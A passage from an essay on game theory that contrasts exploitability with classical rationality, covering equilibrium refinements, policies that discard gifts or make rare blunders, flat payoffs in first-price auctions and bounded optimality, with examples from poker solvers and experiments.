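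This theorem describes what the players expect of each other, which can differ from their policies. In rock-paper-scissors, it implies that each expects the other to play every move with probability one third. A player with that expectation expects to earn 0 on average whatever it does. So Rowena can be rational even if she has decided on Rock in advance, provided Colin doesn't know. Her policy can then be as exploitable as possible, even under these strong assumptions.

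A recent argument gets closer to equilibrium play with weaker assumptions. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, consider theories that say which actions are plausible in a game and in every smaller game made by removing actions. They impose two conditions:

- A single belief about the opponent must make all of a player's plausible actions best responses.
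- Plausible actions must stay plausible when implausible ones are removed.

In almost every two-player zero-sum game, the plausible actions are exactly those that equilibrium policies sometimes use. The proof of this doesn't establish how often a policy should use each one. In rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move called Well, Rock is implausible because the equilibrium never plays it. Paper is plausible, but a policy that plays it every time loses every game to Scissors.

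### Zero exploitability without rationality

A policy can have a small gap without being rational. A machine could play Rock-Paper-Scissors by rolling a die and choosing Rock on 1 or 2, Paper on 3 or 4, and Scissors on 5 or 6. Its exploitability would be 0, but it would have no beliefs or goals.

The same can happen to a player who does have beliefs. Someone who wants to win and is certain that the opponent will play Scissors, but still rolls the die, also has an exploitability of 0. By their own beliefs, however, they give up one point per round.

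Aumann and Brandenburger give a similar case in a coordination game. Rowena and Colin each earn 2 if both choose the first option, 1 if both choose the second and 0 otherwise. Colin thinks Rowena is equally likely to choose either, so he expects to earn 1 from the first option and 0.5 from the second, but he chooses the second. If Rowena happens to choose it too, they are in a Nash equilibrium and his best-response gap is zero. Aumann and Brandenburger remark that players can always "blunder into" an equilibrium by accident.

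Low exploitability does show that the policy would be nearly rational for a player who believed the opponent was perfect, because a policy with exploitability $e$ is within $e$ of a best response to perfect play. The die-rolling machine behaves as such a player might, although it has no beliefs.

### The gift that a policy throws away

A policy with low exploitability can also make bad decisions. In one simple zero-sum game, the opponent can either end play at once, with both players getting nothing, or give the policy 10 units. The policy can then keep the units or throw them away, in which case they go back to the opponent. The opponent has no reason to give the units, so the value of the game is 0.

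A policy that gives the gift back also earns 0 whatever the opponent does, so its exploitability is 0, even though keeping the gift would earn 10. If the policy gave back the 10 units and lost 1 more, its exploitability would rise only to 1. In general, an error made after a gift adds to exploitability only to the extent that it loses more than the gift was worth.

Standard software produces policies like this. Miltersen and Sørensen's *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* describes a game called Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles a deck, and player 1 may stop or offer player 2 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card is the ace of spades. The game-theory program Gambit computed an equilibrium in which player 2 always guesses that it is. That guess wins about $19 on average, compared with about $981 for guessing that it isn't. The mistake doesn't increase exploitability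 because player 1 never makes the offer in equilibrium.

They found another example in Kuhn poker with an added option to raise. Player 1 holds the ace, the highest card, and checks. Player 2 bets, and player 1 calls instead of raising, although player 1 cannot lose. This situation arises in equilibrium because player 2 sometimes bluffs. Calling wins as much as raising against a perfect opponent, who would fold to a raise, but it wins one chip less against anyone who would wrongly call the raise.

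### Preparing for mistakes

Game theorists have proposed stricter kinds of equilibrium, called refinements, to rule out such behavior. Many build on Reinhard Selten's idea of the trembling hand, in which every player takes every available action with at least a small probability $\xi$. In the gift game, the opponent then hands over the 10 units at least a fraction $\xi$ of the time. A policy that throws them away loses up to about $10\xi$ units per game on average, so the best policy keeps them as often as it can. As $\xi$ shrinks toward zero, this best policy gets closer to always keeping the gift.

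Different refinements make different assumptions about mistakes:

- In a sequential equilibrium, players act optimally in every situation, given a consistent belief about how it came about.
- In a two-player normal-form perfect equilibrium, nobody uses a policy if another policy is never worse and sometimes better.
- In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, players also allow for the opponent's future mistakes at every decision. Such an equilibrium meets both of the conditions above.
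- In a proper equilibrium, players assume that costly mistakes are much rarer than cheap ones.

*Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) shows why the last condition can matter. In its game Matching Pennies on Christmas Morning, Bob hides a penny heads or tails up, and Alice wins it if she guesses correctly. Bob may also give her a penny before she guesses. In the equilibrium that Gambit found, Alice guesses at random if she gets no gift but always guesses heads if she gets one. Bob can then hide the penny tails up and give her another, leaving her with 1 penny, whereas guessing at random would give her 1.5 on average.

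The table shows which refinements rule out each error. In the second row, Guess-the-Ace has an added rule that lets player 1 give away another $1,000 after the guess. Player 2 might then guess badly, hoping that only a bad guess earns the second gift.

| Error | Sequential | Normal-form perfect | Quasi-perfect | Proper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the ace of spades | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
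| The same, hoping for a second gift | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Calling with the best hand instead of raising | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Always guessing heads after a gift | No | No | No | Yes |

Refinements can't provide a neutral test of rationality, because each depends on a theory of how opponents make mistakes. In another of Miltersen and Sørensen's games, player 1 chooses between two positions. If player 2 then makes a mistake, player 1 wins 1 in the first position and 2 in the second. In the proper equilibrium, player 1 chooses the first position two thirds of the time, on the theory that player 2 will work harder to avoid the mistake that loses more. A player who thought both mistakes equally likely would always choose the second position. By the same logic, proper play in tic-tac-toe means opening in the center with a probability of only 1/13.

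Extensive-form perfect equilibrium, Selten's refinement, has players allow for their own future mistakes as well as their opponents'. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) points out that this can change an earlier decision even as the probability of those mistakes shrinks to zero. For example, a player might avoid a good line of play because of errors it will almost certainly never make.

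### The rare blunder

A policy with exactly zero exploitability can throw away gifts, but it can't make costly errors in situations that chance alone brings about. With a small positive exploitability it can. Suppose a policy plays perfectly except after a chance event with probability 0.0001, when it makes a blunder that costs 100 units. The blunder adds only

$$0.0001 \times 100 = 0.01$$

to its exploitability. Another policy might lose 0.01 in every game through slightly inaccurate play. The two have the same exploitability, although one makes a terrible decision and the other never does. A tester who watched 1,000 games would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the blunder.

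If a game starts with a publicly visible chance event that has probability $q$, a policy with exploitability $e$ can lose up to $e/q$ on average after that event. Cepheus's exploitability, about 0.001 big blinds, would allow an average loss of nearly 10 big blinds in one deal out of 10,000, though nobody has shown that Cepheus plays any situation that badly.

The situation's small probability limits exploitability only if the opponent can't influence that probability. If the opponent could bring the situation about without giving up any payoff, the exploitability would be 100. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, which rarely arise in ordinary games, became serious because an opponent could set them up.

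Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, used a measure that detects both thrown-away gifts and rare blunders. For each information set, they assumed that play had reached it and calculated how much the player could gain by switching to a best response from there on. The measure is the largest of these gains, which is 10 in the gift game and 100 in the rare-blunder example.

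Kroer and colleagues tested the measure in a larger version of Leduc hold'em with ten cards, where its highest possible value was 22 chips. CFR+ and another standard method, the excessive gap technique (EGT), quickly approached an equilibrium, but their strategies still had large errors in situations they rarely reached. When the researchers required EGT to play every action with at least a small probability, the largest error was about 100 times smaller.

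The best minimum probabilities were between 0.005 and 0.01. With 0.001, the method took a long time to correct errors in rare situations, and with 0.05 or more, the forced mistakes themselves harmed play. The minimum hardly slowed the initial fall in exploitability, but it eventually prevented any further fall. The result was slightly more exploitability but much better play after unlikely events.

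Another approach is to examine individual actions. *Mistakes in Games* (2019) proposes a definition of mistaken actions that includes more than dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. It suggests that people playing large games with hidden information probably make many mistakes under this definition but choose very few dominated actions. A poker player who makes unusually few mistakes might be getting illegal help from a solver.

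### When large deviations cost little

A policy can also have a small gap and behave nothing like an equilibrium policy. Suppose action A always gives a payoff of 0 and action B always gives -0.001. The equilibrium policy never chooses B, but a policy that always chooses B has an exploitability of only 0.001. Economists call payoffs flat when a large change in behavior barely changes them.

Researchers have debated flat payoffs in first-price auctions, where everyone submits a sealed bid and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. In experiments, people consistently bid above the equilibrium for bidders who care only about their average winnings. Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, argued that researchers should measure how much money these bids cost people, not how far they are from equilibrium. He concluded that the evidence against the simple equilibrium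 models was too weak to reject them.

A two-bidder auction shows why a mistaken bid can lose little money. Each bidder privately values the prize at an amount between $0 and $10, all equally likely, and in equilibrium bids half of it. Suppose you value the prize at $6 and your opponent follows the equilibrium. If you bid $3, you win 60% of the time and earn $3 when you win, for an average of $1.80. If you bid $3.60, you win 72% of the time and earn $2.40 when you win, for an average of about $1.73. Bidding 20% too much costs you only 7 cents, or 4% of your expected earnings.

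Harrison had criticized experiments by Cox, Smith and Walker, who replied in a 1992 comment, also titled *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, that he reported only the median loss. A middling bid has little chance of winning, so changing it hardly affects expected earnings. They quote Daniel Friedman's objection that Harrison's procedure "can hide many large losses under more numerous small losses." In one series of their experiments, equilibrium bidding would have earned an average of $48.42 per experiment, while the participants earned $22.48. Paying three times as much had no significant effect on bids. In later experiments with payoffs up to 20 times as high, bids either did not change or rose slightly further above the equilibrium.

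Cox and colleagues suggest that the bidders may have been risk-averse. If so, they gave up money on average for a better chance of winning, and may have been maximizing what they cared about. A gap measured in dollars would then misrepresent their rationality because dollars would be the wrong payoffs.

They also object to calling a loss of utility small. Multiplying all of a player's utilities by 100 changes none of the player's choices but makes the gap 100 times as large. The same is true of exploitability, so a figure of 0.01 means little without a reference point, such as the 750 mbb/g a poker player loses by always folding.

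In *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games*, Fudenberg and Levine (1997) estimated how much people lost by playing suboptimally in three experiments. The average losses ranged from $0.03 to $0.64 per player, with stakes of $2 to $30. They also accounted for what the players could have learned. In a game with several moves, people may never see what follows an action nobody takes, so a choice that is suboptimal given how others really play can still be the best one given the available information.

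People came close to maximizing their earnings in these three experiments, but this made their behavior predictable in only one, where the small losses implied a narrow range of outcomes. These losses also don't measure exploitability, because the participants played other people rather than worst-case opponents.

### Judging conduct instead of thought

Exploitability has a practical advantage over the classical definition of rationality because we can calculate it without knowing what a player believes. It's often unclear whether a neural network has beliefs at all. Language models can state beliefs when asked, but the models Kingston and colleagues tested in small poker games often didn't act on the beliefs they stated.

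In *Epistemic Experiments*, Healy asked participants in several classic games what they expected others to do and how much they valued each outcome. In the centipede game, players take turns either passing or ending the game, and in the standard equilibrium for selfish players, the first player ends it immediately. Healy found that selfish players passed early on because they correctly expected altruistic opponents to pass back. Many people who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, knew that they would get an outcome they liked less. A calculation based only on money might not have distinguished altruism from error.

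Exploitability avoids questions about beliefs by assuming the worst possible opponent. That assumption suits a casino or a security system, which may face people looking for any weakness. It is less suitable for a player who has good evidence that the opponent is weak. Measuring exploitability also still requires the right payoffs.

A defender of the measure can also say that it is meant to test behavior, not thought. On this view, it doesn't matter that the die-rolling machine has no beliefs, since no opponent can win from it on average. This is a good answer if we only want to know whether the machine is safe to play against. But throwing away 10 units is also behavior, and exploitability doesn't detect it. For that, we need to look at how the policy plays after an opponent's mistake.

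Changing the game gives better evidence about whether a policy responds to goals. Suppose a win with Rock now pays 2 instead of 1, at the loser's expense. The equilibrium becomes Rock 1/4, Paper 1/2 and Scissors 1/4. The die-rolling machine still plays each move a third of the time, so an opponent who always plays Rock now wins an average of 1/3 per round. A policy that stayed hard to exploit under many different payoffs, including ones it had never trained on, would be much more likely to be choosing its actions for their consequences. It could still fail to take advantage of an opponent's mistakes, so we would also have to test how it plays after them.

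### The best a given machine can do

Perfect play may be impossible for a player with limited memory, time or randomness. Bounded optimality, an idea from AI research, asks only for the best policy that a particular machine can run. If $\Pi_M$ is the set of policies that machine $M$ can run, the avoidable part of a policy's exploitability is

$$\varepsilon(\pi) - \min_{\pi' \in \Pi_M} \varepsilon(\pi')$$

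A machine that must choose a move in rock-paper-scissors using exactly $k$ flips of a fair coin has $2^k$ equally likely sequences of flips, which never divide evenly among the three moves. Dividing them as equally as possible gives the minimum exploitability, $1/2^k$. With no flips, every policy has an exploitability of 1, so always playing Rock is as good as anything else. The minimum is 0.5 with one flip and 0.125 with three, so an exploitability of 0.5 is the best possible result for a machine with one flip but four times the minimum for a machine with three.

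A policy that makes a rare blunder can also be boundedly optimal. If fixing the 100-unit error would use memory that prevents more than 0.01 units of average loss elsewhere, a machine with no memory to spare does better to leave the error alone. Similarly, when payoffs are flat, it may not be worth a bidder's time to work out how to earn another 7 cents. Unless it counts the time and effort spent thinking, the classical definition still requires the best choice, however small the difference.

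Policies that throw away the gains from an opponent's mistakes need a different remedy. A policy that keeps the 10 units and one that throws them away both have an exploitability of 0, even if the machine could easily keep them. Keeping them would score better only if we gave the opponent some probability of making mistakes.

A large gap shows that some opponent could win a lot from the policy, but it doesn't show that the player could have done better. Showing that requires a less exploitable policy that the same machine can run. In limit hold'em, CFR-BR found such policies within the same abstractions that ordinary CFR had used, so most of the CFR policies' exploitability was avoidable. Because the CFR policies still beat the CFR-BR policies head to head, they were poor choices only for someone who cared mainly about the worst case.

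We usually don't know the lowest exploitability achievable on a given machine, and failing to find a better policy doesn't establish it. The definition of exploitability also assumes a worst-case opponent with unlimited computing power, which no real opponent has. A bounded player may reasonably accept weaknesses that would take its opponents centuries to find, but it is harder to justify accepting weaknesses that an opponent with similar resources can find in an afternoon.
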